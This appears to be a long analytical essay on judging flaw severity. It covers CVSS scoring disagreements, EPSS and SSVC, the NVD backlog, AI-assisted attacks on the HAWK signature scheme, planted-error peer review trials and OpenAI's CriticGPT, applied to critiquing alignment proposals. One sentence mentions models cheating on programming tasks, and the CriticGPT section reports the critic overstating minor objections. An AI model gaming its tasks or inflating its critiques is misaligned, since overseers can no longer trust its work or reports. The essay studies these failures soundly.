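Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. The results suggest that unclear definitions caused more of the disagreement than a lack of expertise did.

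Participants also gave substantial scores to findings that do no damage on their own. One was a web server that reveals its software version, which helps an attacker look up known flaws, though there may be none to exploit. Under FIRST's rules, a finding that causes no damage should score 0, but only about 9% of participants gave this one a 0, and most rated it medium. A medium score is easy to reach because, when the information is freely available over the network, rating the loss of confidentiality "low" instead of "none" raises the score from 0 to 5.3. One participant thought a rating was too high and chose "physical" as the attack vector to lower it. A scale with no easy way to record a finding as true but minor encourages raters to exaggerate nitpicks or adjust their answers to fit a verdict they have already reached.

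The published database has inconsistencies too. *The Flaw Within*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, used software to group 124,034 NVD entries by the meaning of their descriptions. About 10% of the entries (12,866) were in groups where similar descriptions had different scores. Privileges Required was the most common source of disagreement and differed in about half of the inconsistent groups. Descriptions often omit what access an attacker needs, and that access can depend on how people install the software. Wunder and colleagues had left Privileges Required out of their main comparison because it depends so much on context.

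Some of the 12,866 entries have correct scores, because a group counts as inconsistent if even one score differs. For example, three flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise product had identical descriptions but scored 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. Zhang and colleagues looked up the original reports and found that the flaws were different and the scores fitted them. Somebody had apparently copied the first description into the other two entries.

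Independent organisations also disagree about the same flaw. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (Croft, Babar and Li, 2021) compared ratings of Firefox flaws from its bug tracker, the security team at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the NVD. The correlations were weak. Of ten flaws that Mozilla fixed in one release, just two had the same rank in all three sources. Mozilla's team put two others in its top category, while the NVD gave them its lowest rating for that release. Some disagreement is reasonable because the sources define severity differently, but someone deciding what to fix first would get a different order from each.

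### Forecasts and decision trees

Cyber Security News' *NIST Proposes Security Metric to Determine Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that attackers use only about 5% of known vulnerabilities and that organisations typically fix 16% of theirs per month. The 5% covers vulnerabilities of every severity, and the share is probably higher among those with high scores. But if half of all vulnerabilities scored 7 or more, attackers would use at most 10% of those, even if they used no others.

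The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model, trained on records of past attacks, that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. As the SANS Internet Storm Center points out, an unexploited flaw with a severity score of 9.8 in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than a flaw scoring 6.5 that criminals are using to spread ransomware. Suppose the first flaw would cost a company $10 million if exploited but has a 0.1% chance of exploitation, while the second would cost $1 million and has a 30% chance. The expected losses are $10,000 and $300,000, so the company should fix the second flaw first.

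*Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month. The NVD already had about 210,000 entries by March 2023, so this is less than 6% of the total. These attacks give the developers enough data to measure whether each version predicts better than the last. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, is a 23% improvement on version 4. But a model trained on past attacks may do worse if AI changes which flaws attackers can exploit.

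A 30-day forecast also doesn't show whether attackers have already used a flaw. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, propose combining successive EPSS forecasts to estimate the chance that they have. If a flaw had a 5% chance of exploitation in each of twelve independent periods, the chance that attackers exploited it at least once would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. It comes from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In the version for organisations that use the software, an analyst answers four questions:

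- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so?
- How exposed is the system to attackers?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- How much harm could it do to people and to the organisation's work?

The answers lead to one of four actions: defer the fix, include it in scheduled maintenance, make it sooner than scheduled, or make it immediately. If attackers are already using an automated attack against a system on the open internet and could cause very serious harm, the tree leads to an immediate fix. If there is no known attack, the system is barely exposed, attackers couldn't automate one and the harm would be small, the tree leads to deferring the fix. Software suppliers use a different tree because they have different decisions to make.

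Analysts can still disagree about the answers, and experts must judge which answers should lead to which action. But the tree shows whether a disagreement matters. If two analysts disagree about automation and both answers lead to an immediate fix, they don't need to settle the question first.

### More reports than anyone can score

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, tried to analyse every vulnerability until April 2026. NIST (2026) said that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that they were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year before. Its staff analysed almost 42,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that began in early 2024.

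NIST still lists every vulnerability but now gives priority to three groups. According to SecurityWeek (2026), these are flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has listed as known to be exploited, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software that the government has defined as critical. NIST labels the rest "lowest priority", though anyone can ask it to analyse a particular flaw. NIST admits that the rules may miss some dangerous flaws. It can apply them without calculating severity scores, which helps when there are too many reports to score.

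AI is responsible for some of the pressure, but it's unclear how much. NIST's announcement doesn't mention AI, and the backlog began before the most capable bug-finding models existed. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) predicts that the number of reports will grow because Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected security researchers access to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber. It also reports that Katie Noble, a board member of the CVE Program (which issues the identifiers), warned that the surge in reports produced with AI is straining the programme.

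NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted a flaw has already given one. This saves work, but readers who see only the submitter's score won't know whether NIST would have disagreed. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Artica PFMS as of 09/17/2025* (2025) compares NIST's ratings with those of one submitter, and the two agreed on only 140 of 264 metric values. For one flaw, the submitter said an attacker needed local access and high privileges, while NIST's analyst said the attack worked over the network and required no privileges.

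### Applying this to alignment proposals

FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the eight metric values behind it. Two raters who disagree can then see whether they differ over, say, privileges or user interaction. Critics of alignment proposals could do the same with a form like the one Gohar and colleagues designed, as long as it covers how likely the stated conditions are and what a repair would require. Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, could agree about the consequences of a flaw but disagree about how likely it was to appear.

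Reviewers could also copy the test that Wunder and colleagues ran. After one reviewer labels objections by severity, a second reviewer, or the same one several months later, could label them again without seeing the earlier labels. If many labels differed, readers would know not to rely on small differences in severity. The test doesn't require knowing which objections are right, but agreement wouldn't prove that the labels were correct, since reviewers can share a mistake.

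A decision tree would suit objections to alignment proposals better than a universal score such as CVSS, which is designed to rate a flaw without regard to particular users' purposes. The severity of an objection depends on the claim being made, and a tree can start with that claim and the decision that depends on it. A company deciding whether to release a model could ask whether the safety argument needs the disputed premise, whether other evidence supports the conclusion, and whether the flaw can be repaired before release. Each path could end in an action, such as releasing the model, restricting it or waiting.

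EPSS is the part of software security that alignment researchers can't copy. Its developers can check whether attackers exploited about 10% of the flaws to which it gave a 10% chance of exploitation. Nobody can do this for objections that predict how a superintelligence will behave, because there is no record of such systems failing or working safely. Researchers have records of smaller failures, such as models cheating on programming tasks, and could test forecasts of those. But Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much failures in weaker systems reveal about stronger ones, so a critic's success in forecasting small failures wouldn't settle how far to trust their forecasts of large ones.

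Without such a record, researchers could still build a formula from expert opinion, as FIRST did. The formula might match the experts' scores to within a fraction of a point, but if the experts were wrong about which flaws matter, its scores would be wrong too.

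## Three attacks on the HAWK signature scheme

Cryptographers rely less on expert opinion to judge severity than people who score software flaws do. The designers of a cryptographic scheme publish an estimate of how much computing an attacker would need, and anyone who finds an attack that needs less has shown that the estimate was too high. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published three correct attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The first led the designers to reword an assumption, the second refuted a claim about extra security properties, and the third ended the scheme.

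A digital signature proves who sent a message. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Large quantum computers could forge most of the signatures in use today, so in 2022 NIST asked for additional schemes that would resist them. HAWK was one of 40 candidates in the first round, and in May 2026 it became one of nine to reach the third. Its designers meant the smaller version, HAWK-512, to be at least as hard to break as the standard cipher AES-128, and HAWK-1024 to match AES-256.

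Small size was HAWK's main attraction. According to the designers' Hawk website, a HAWK-512 public key is 1,024 bytes and a signature is 555. In *High-level comments on additional signature schemes* (2026), a discussion on NIST's forum, Bo Lin pointed out that some smart-card readers handle only 9,600 bits per second. At that speed, a HAWK-512 key and signature take about 1.3 seconds to send. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) quotes NIST's reasons for advancing HAWK, including its strong performance and its need for only integer arithmetic.

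HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points. The secret key is a set of steps that can be combined to reach every point in the grid. The public key gives the lengths of these steps and the angles between them, but not their coordinates. In two dimensions, the secret steps might be (2, 1) and (1, 1). The public key would contain their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and the number 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which fixes the angle. An attacker needs to find any whole-number steps with the same lengths and angle, such as (1, 2) and (1, 1). This is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK-512 uses 1,024 dimensions.

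### A reworded assumption

The designers had proved that anyone who could forge HAWK signatures could also win a game in which the player receives a public key and many short vectors, which are short moves from one lattice point to another, and has to produce a new short vector. Trivial changes to a given vector, such as reversing its direction, don't count. The game resembles a real attack because every signature reveals a short vector.

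In 2024 Hengyi Luo and colleagues found another easy way to turn one short vector into a different one, using only the public key. The designers hadn't listed this method as trivial, so anyone could use it to win the game, and the proof no longer gave a reason to think forgery was hard. The designers added the method to their list in February 2025. Their website mentions no change to the scheme itself.

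In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) soon gave an independent reason for the new definition, which would otherwise look like monster-barring because it redefined the game to exclude an awkward case. They showed that anyone who found a further symmetry of this kind could also recover secret keys with much less computation. The list of known symmetries was therefore probably complete, unless HAWK's keys were weaker than people thought.

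The proof also mattered less than it seemed to. Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, notes in slides about the scheme that at HAWK's actual sizes the public key already provides a vector short enough to win. The proof supported the general design, but the designers had chosen the sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need. The security of real keys therefore didn't depend on the argument that Luo and colleagues had undercut, and the repair was minor.

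### Malformed keys

The usual definition of a secure signature assumes that the signer generated the key honestly. NIST also wanted protection against people who design a key to cheat, and HAWK's specification claimed several such protections, known as BUFF ("beyond unforgeability features"). One is that a signature is valid for only one message. Without it, a dishonest signer could sign a contract and later claim to have signed a different document.

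Dao refuted the claim that HAWK has BUFF security in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (June 2026). HAWK's verification program barely checks whether a public key is valid, so an attacker can register a malformed key for which an all-zero signature is valid for almost any message. Dao used such keys to break three of the BUFF properties. Other researchers had published proofs that HAWK had these properties, but they had overlooked one case and, in three steps, had assumed without saying so that an attacker's key would look like an honestly generated one.

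HAWK's key generator already enforces a minimum length that would rule out these keys, and Dao suggests that the verifier enforce it too, which would block the attacks Dao found. Dao proves that the check restores the guarantee of one message per signature for a restricted class called constant keys, but doesn't claim that it restores full BUFF security. A general method can also add BUFF security to signature schemes, but it makes signatures longer.

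Dao's attack is decisive against the claim that HAWK as specified had these properties. It only weakens the case for HAWK as a whole, because it doesn't let anyone forge a signature under an honest person's key.

### A false alarm

A few days later, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described what would have been the worst of the three attacks. It would recover secret keys in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a fixed power of the key's size, so larger keys would give little protection. But the attack relied on four unproven assumptions, and the researchers said they weren't yet claiming that HAWK was broken.

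Saarinen spent two days programming the attack with help from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version of size 8 and in none of 51 attempts at size 16. A quantity related to the number of attempts needed grew about 360-fold between the two sizes. The researchers had estimated that the number of attempts would grow roughly as the cube of the size, or about 8-fold when the size doubles. Cong Ling, one of the researchers, later acknowledged that an assumption was invalid.

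### The missing symmetry

HAWK starts from the simplest lattice, the points with whole-number coordinates. This lattice has an enormous number of symmetries, since swapping two axes or reversing one leaves it unchanged. But the public key hides the axes, so an attacker could compute only a few of these symmetries from the key.

Van Gent and Pulles had worked out in 2025 what one more symmetry would do. In two dimensions, for example, swapping the axes moves most points but leaves those on the diagonal, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), where they are. These fixed points form a one-dimensional lattice inside the two-dimensional one. In HAWK, a new symmetry would similarly lead the attacker to a lattice with at most half as many dimensions, and a short vector in it would reveal a working key. Van Gent and Pulles wrote that this "would halve the number of security bits".

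They knew of no such symmetry, so they said their work did not affect HAWK's security. They took the result as evidence that symmetries were hard to find, but added that HAWK's underlying problem might instead be easier than people assumed. Their objection needed only one more premise, that an attacker could find such a symmetry.

Straznickas and Weis supplied this premise in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* on July 28, 2026. Both work at Anthropic, and its model Claude Mythos Preview did most of the mathematics. According to Anthropic, the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the person directing the model was not an expert on lattices. One copy of the model dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

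To keep keys small, HAWK packs its coordinates into polynomials. Reversing the sign of every odd power is a symmetry of this number system that earlier attacks hadn't used. Straznickas and Weis compare the secret steps before and after the reversal. The matrix that turns one set into the other is a shortest vector in a lattice that anyone can compute from the public key. For HAWK-512, this lattice has 512 dimensions instead of 1,024. The matrix provides the missing symmetry, and the 2025 method then produces a working key. The largest search involves 257 dimensions, the number van Gent and Pulles's formula gives.

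Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) soon followed with a different attack, submitted on July 30 in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*. For HAWK-512, it needs searches in up to 385 dimensions. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, van Gent says only one modest step had been missing from the earlier work. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that three or four previous attacks had come very close.

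### Why the exponent did not halve

Cryptographers write the cost of an attack as a power of 2, so each reduction of 1 in the exponent halves the work. The designers had published a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for practice. Anthropic puts the cost of recovering a HAWK-256 key at 2^64 before the attack and 2^38 after it, a saving of about 67 million times. (The paper's own starting figure is slightly lower, at 2^62.)

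For the two main sizes, Straznickas and Weis used the designers' method, which counts gates (elementary operations on bits). The block size is the number of dimensions in each search.

| | HAWK-512 before | HAWK-512 after | HAWK-1024 before | HAWK-1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block size | 452 | 257 | 940 | 513 |
| Cost of one search | 2^141 | 2^86 | 2^278 | 2^158 |
| Number of searches | 2^9 | 2^22 | 2^10 | 2^24 |
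| Total cost | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The attack roughly halves the block size but lowers the exponent only from 150 to 108, rather than to 75. Most of the difference comes from the number of searches. The designers assumed 512 searches for HAWK-512, a lower bound for the old attack, while Straznickas and Weis allow for about 4 million, enough to guarantee that the new attack succeeds. The block size also falls by slightly less than half, from 452 to 257, because the first figure is a practical estimate and the second is a proven maximum. The exponent for a single search shrinks a little less than the block size does.

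Straznickas and Weis also estimated the new attack using the looser method that the designers had used for the old one. This gives block sizes of 205 and 432 and total work of about 2^81 and 2^146.5. The exponents are 54% and 51% of the original ones, close to the halving that van Gent and Pulles had predicted.

### Secure or small

Anthropic says the two main sizes remain impractical to attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that recovering a HAWK-256 key on a 96-core server is expected to take about 3 hours and 42 minutes. On the looser estimate, HAWK-512 takes about a billion times as much work. If the time grew in proportion, that server would need about 450,000 years, and 100,000 such servers would need between four and five years, without counting the extra memory. Few attackers could afford that, but the designers had promised a far larger margin.

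Larger keys would restore the security margin, because the computation the attack needs still grows exponentially. On the looser estimate, HAWK-1024 now offers almost the security that the designers had claimed for HAWK-512. But its public key and signature together take up 3,661 bytes instead of 1,579, signing takes about twice as long, and generating a key takes about five times as long. On the slow card reader, sending them would take about 3 seconds instead of 1.3. According to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026), a participant in NIST's forum had already noted that HAWK-1024 was about as large as ML-DSA-44, an existing standard.

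The designers withdrew HAWK on July 29, saying on the HAWK website that doubling the parameters or using more complex lattices would make it uncompetitive with other lattice schemes, including ones already standardised. Straznickas and Weis estimate that in number systems without the symmetry, a related attack would still cut the block size to about 72% of its old value. Switching to one of those systems might have added less overhead than the other repairs, but the keys would still have to grow.

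Ducas told Leiden University that HAWK was not completely broken, because people could still use it securely, though not efficiently enough to compete. He said of the pursuit of efficiency, "We went one step too far". The attack was decisive because HAWK had claimed to be both secure and small, and the known repairs restored security by giving up the small size. ARC's contest likewise ruled out alignment methods that would make AI uncompetitive.

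### What counts as a break

Cryptographers can call a scheme broken when an attack takes less computation than the scheme's designers claimed, even if the attack is still impractical. HAWK-512 was broken in this sense. SIKE, an earlier NIST candidate, failed much more completely, as researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

Anthropic announced a faster attack on a reduced version of the AES-128 cipher on the same day as the HAWK attack. It doesn't break any scheme in use. AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds of scrambling, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The best attack of its type on seven rounds had a stage in which the attacker tried 256 possible values. Claude found a calculation that gives the same result for all 256, so the attacker can skip that stage. The calculation takes extra work, but with other improvements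 the attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

The attack still requires the encrypted versions of about 2^105 chosen blocks of data, or roughly 6.5 × 10^32 bytes, and it doesn't apply to the full ten rounds of AES-128. It improves on a long line of research, but as an objection to the claim that AES-128 is secure, it is close to a nitpick. A large speed-up is little evidence of a severe flaw unless the faster attack contradicts something the designers claimed.

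Saarinen gives a similar example involving Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme. In 2026 researchers found a way to tell certain McEliece public keys from random data. The security proofs for Classic McEliece don't assume that its keys look random, so this result doesn't undermine them. The researchers also outlined a method for decrypting messages, which would be far more serious if it worked. They hadn't run it from start to finish even on a toy version, and Saarinen treats it as a conjecture.

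### Why agreement came quickly

The designers withdrew HAWK within a day of the attack's publication, but Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, so they had weeks to check it. According to Qtonic Quantum, an outside cryptographer on NIST's forum confirmed the result within about five hours.

HAWK's designers had stated how much security each version should provide and how they calculated it. Straznickas and Weis used the same calculation, so nobody had to argue about how little computation an attack must need to count as a break. They also released a program that recovers HAWK-256 keys and ran it on two public keys. HAWK's own software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys. People could then compare HAWK with existing rivals such as ML-DSA to judge how large a repaired version could be before there was little reason to choose it.

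The AES attack was harder to check because nobody can collect enough data to run it. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic ran a complete attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key and measured the parts of the real attack separately. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the method. Nobody doubted how severe the attack was, since it clearly did not affect the full cipher.

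Forum participants expected AI to produce more such claims than people could check by hand. Qtonic Quantum reports that the participants asked that future AI-assisted attacks come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on scaled-down targets.

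## Planted errors and reviewing rules in scientific peer review

Straznickas and Weis could prove their attack on HAWK worked, because they could use it to recover keys. But peer reviewers, the researchers who advise a journal or conference on whether to publish a paper, usually have to judge a flaw from the text alone. To measure how well they do this, experimenters have planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers reported.

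### The BMJ trial

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. They disguised three published papers about ways of organising medical care and added nine major and five minor methodological errors to each. They thought the resulting papers were poor enough that reviewers should reject them.

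The researchers themselves decided which errors were major. They counted a major error as found if the review mentioned it, however seriously the reviewer took it, so the counts measure detection, not judgements of severity.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors planted in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about two thirds or more each time. Schroter and colleagues warn editors especially against relying on reviewers to catch errors about a study's context, such as the reasons for doing it.

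Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance so that the groups are alike at the start. If the assignment is biased, a difference in outcomes may come from the patients instead of the treatment. In Pollock's terms, this is an undercutting defeater, because the treatment may still work but the trial no longer shows it.

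More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Finding the error may have led reviewers to reject the paper, or careful reviewers may have been stricter. Those who noticed the error but didn't reject the paper apparently didn't think it was fatal, even though nobody can redo the randomisation of a finished trial.

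### What training changed

After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a control group got no training. The second paper arrived two to three months after the training and the third about six months after that.

| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 | Major errors found in paper 3 | Recommended rejecting paper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
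| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Package to study at home | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

At best, training helped reviewers find one more error out of nine. By the third paper, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Most people who attended the workshop had expected their reviews to improve.

The effect on recommendations lasted longer. On the third paper, 91% of those who had studied at home recommended rejection, against 74% of the control group. The home-study group may have learned to take flaws more seriously, or they may just have become harsher. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because it included no sound paper, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right every time. Schroter and colleagues also didn't report false alarms. Counting them would matter even more in a test of AI reviewers,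 which find more flaws but also raise more false alarms.

Later reviews of the evidence are no more encouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials, including the BMJ's, and found that training had no effect on review quality, though the results varied a lot between trials. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

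### Flaws that reviewers don't mention

A reviewer may leave out an error because she has already found enough to reject the paper. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, wrote in Times Higher Education about a test in which he sent a paper with eight planted errors to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who had been one of the 300, wrote a letter in reply. She had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but the editors never asked her to.

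Greenhalgh's review did what the editors needed, since one decisive objection is enough to reject a paper. But she would score three out of eight if graded on the number of errors she reported. She thinks many other reviewers would have stopped early too, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may have done so.

This can't explain all the missed errors. In the 2008 analysis, reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did, and a decision to reject it can't be why they stopped looking.

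Baxt and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998). They sent about 200 reviewers at an emergency medicine journal an invented report of a migraine drug trial, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. On average, the reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors. Those who recommended rejection found about 39% of them, while the few who recommended acceptance found about 17%. About two thirds of the reviewers failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. This is more worrying than a low total, because a reviewer can overlook ten small errors and still reach the right verdict, but an unsupported conclusion may be the only objection that matters.

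### When reviewers prefer one result

Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested whether a paper's result affects how many errors reviewers find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* summarises the trial, in which 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals each assessed one of two versions of an invented paper. The paper compared a single dose of antibiotics before surgery with a dose before surgery plus 24 hours of treatment afterwards. One version reported that one treatment worked better, while the other reported no clear difference.

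According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the researchers chose this question because the two answers would be equally likely to affect patient care. Both versions contained the same five subtle errors in the same places. The reviewers knew they might receive a test paper during the year, but not which paper it was.

| | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
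| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |

Reviewers found twice as many errors in the version that reported no difference between the treatments. They also scored its methods section lower, although that section was identical in both versions. The preference for the positive version was clearer at one journal, where 98% of reviewers recommended publishing it and 71% recommended publishing the other. At the second journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

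A paper's language can make reviewers less critical, as can liking its result. Science News also describes an experiment by Povl Riis, a former editor of the Danish Medical Journal, in which Scandinavian reviewers read a paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version stronger and missed more of its planted errors.

The errors in the antibiotics paper were real in both versions. A critic who dislikes a proposal's conclusion may therefore raise only correct objections and still give a misleading picture, because she has searched harder than she would have if she liked the conclusion. Suppose two proposals have 20 small flaws each, and reviewers find flaws at the rates in this trial, about 17% when the conclusion is unwelcome and 8% when it is welcome. They would list about three flaws in the unwelcome proposal and fewer than two in the welcome one. Someone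 who compared the lists would think the unwelcome proposal was much worse.

A flaw that defeats a proposal is just as serious when a hostile critic finds it. The greater danger is that people who like the conclusion will miss it. Critics of alignment proposals can guard against both exaggerating flaws and missing them by asking whether they would have raised an objection, and called it fatal, if the same argument had led to the opposite conclusion. It also helps to have at least one reviewer who would be glad if the proposal worked and one who expects it to fail.

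This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Emerson and colleagues studied surgeons' preference for positive results, not a dispute in which reviewers had defended one side for years. Such reviewers may be more biased, but they may also know the likely flaws better.

### Major and minor comments

Many journals ask reviewers to separate major comments from minor ones. Major comments usually concern whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and minor ones deal with matters such as wording, labels and missing details. Journals draw the line in different places. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* defines it explicitly for errors that journals had already corrected in print. It classes an error as major if it affects a trial's main outcome and therefore its conclusions, and as minor if it affects the analysis or interpretation of an outcome but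 not the conclusions.

By this test, 6 of the 38 errors were major, 20 were minor and 12 were trivial. One major error was a study length of 158 weeks instead of 216, which would change what the study showed about the drug even though it looks like a slip. The minor errors included mislabelled measures of variation for secondary outcomes, which sound more technical but matter less.

Reviewers also have to consider whether the authors can repair a flaw. *Reasons Reviewers Reject and Accept Manuscripts* (2001) treats overstated results and the wrong statistical test as fixable, but a poor study design or unsuitable measuring instruments as probably fatal. Authors can rerun a calculation on data they already have, but they have to collect new data to fix a badly designed study. The paper also lists poor writing as probably fatal, which is harder to justify on these grounds because authors can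 rewrite a manuscript. However, an editor with many other submissions may not want to wait.

### What counts as a reason to reject

Machine learning conferences have to distinguish decisive objections from nitpicks on a large scale. ICLR (2026), one of the largest, accepted or rejected 13,763 papers based on 76,139 reviews, or about 5.5 per paper.

ICLR asks reviewers to recommend acceptance or rejection and give one or two key reasons. It also asks them to suggest improvements and make clear that these don't necessarily affect the recommendation. In a sample review that ICLR considers good, the reviewer gives four reasons for rejecting a paper, including that theory and experiments fail to justify its algorithm. The review ends with 14 points that "did not impact the score", such as odd phrases, a missing hyphen and the order of the sections.

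The reviewing rules also exclude some common objections. Under ICLR's rules, failing to beat the best existing results isn't by itself a reason to reject a paper, and authors don't have to compare their work with papers published in the two months before the deadline. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, tells its reviewers not to worry about minor formatting violations. Authors must complete a checklist about their work, but answering "no" to some questions typically isn't grounds for rejection. Reviewers who say a paper isn't new have to cite the earlier work.

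ACL Rolling Review, which manages reviews for the main conferences on computational linguistics, lists objections that are too weak to justify rejection on their own. These include complaints that the results are unsurprising or negative, that the method is too simple, and that the authors could have run one more experiment. Communications of the ACM has a similar list for computer science, with a reply to each complaint. The reply to "too simple" is that the idea may be very useful and that nobody has developed and published it before.

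As with alignment proposals, how serious these objections are depends on the claim. Failing to beat the best existing system refutes a paper whose main claim is that its system is the best, but it is not a flaw in a paper that explains why a method works.

NeurIPS explicitly makes the seriousness of an objection depend on the type of contribution a paper makes. Authors choose one of five types when they submit, and neither they nor the reviewers can change it later. Under the NeurIPS guidelines for 2026, reviewers shouldn't penalise a theory paper for having no experiments. A paper that reports a negative result need not offer a way round it, but the result must be surprising and important. A "use-inspired" paper has to address a need that already exists outside the conference, so if the authors had invented the need to suit their method, that would be a serious objection.

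Writers could label alignment proposals in the same way, for example as a theoretical idea, a method for current models or a guarantee for all future ones. By doing so, they would set the standard of success before critics began, as ARC did for its contest.

The effect of written rules on what reviewers do is less clear. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely authors reported their studies. Those reminders did not address how to weigh an objection.

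### Do reviewers agree about severity?

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43, or 26%. Each committee accepted roughly 22.5% of the papers. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.225 × 0.775, or about 35%. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

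Medical reviewers don't seem to do much better. At the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* between 2004 and 2008, reviewers of the same manuscript agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on whether to reject it.

Reviewers may disagree about a paper because they found different flaws, even if they would agree on which flaws are serious. Suppose a paper has one fatal error and each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting it, about the average rate for major errors in the BMJ trial. If two reviewers work independently, there is a 42% chance that exactly one of them finds it and only a 9% chance that both do. When only one finds it, they could disagree about the paper even if both would have considered the error fatal. With three such reviewers, the chance that at least one finds it is 66%, and with five it is 83%, though the real figures would be lower if some errors are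 hard for everyone to see.

Committees can also agree about a paper's flaws but disagree about how interesting it is, or about whether it is slightly better than another paper competing for the same place. They may reject the same paper for different reasons, so agreeing on the decision doesn't show that they agree about how severe its flaws are.

Having several reviewers label the same flaws, as in Wunder and colleagues' test, would measure agreement about severity more directly. ICLR already collects some relevant information by requiring reviewers to state what did and didn't change their recommendation after the authors replied. If a reviewer calls a flaw a key reason for rejection, accepts that the authors have fixed it and still recommends rejection without giving a new reason, the flaw probably wasn't decisive.

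## AI critics that find more flaws and raise more false alarms

Human reviewers miss most planted errors, partly because they run out of time or stop once they have found enough to reject a paper. An AI critic can keep listing flaws for as long as anyone wants, but someone then has to work out which are real and which matter.

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that finds mistakes in ChatGPT's answers, mainly in computer code. When people rate answers for reinforcement learning and overlook a bug, training rewards the buggy answer. OpenAI hoped a critic could help raters notice more bugs.

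### Training on planted bugs

To train their critic, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) had contractors add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, then describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by AI models and one made from the contractor's own descriptions.

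The contractors graded each critique from 1 to 7 on several separate questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, and whether it contained a "fake problem". Separate grades distinguish a critique that describes a serious bug but adds a false claim from one that makes two correct nitpicks but misses the bug. The contractors also ranked the critiques overall. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

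CriticGPT reviewed a program that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's address started with "/safedir", so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT identified this problem, which is a decisive objection to the claim that the program blocks access to other folders. It also listed as a flaw that the program could only read files, although the task hadn't mentioned writing to them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of its lesser objections to this program.

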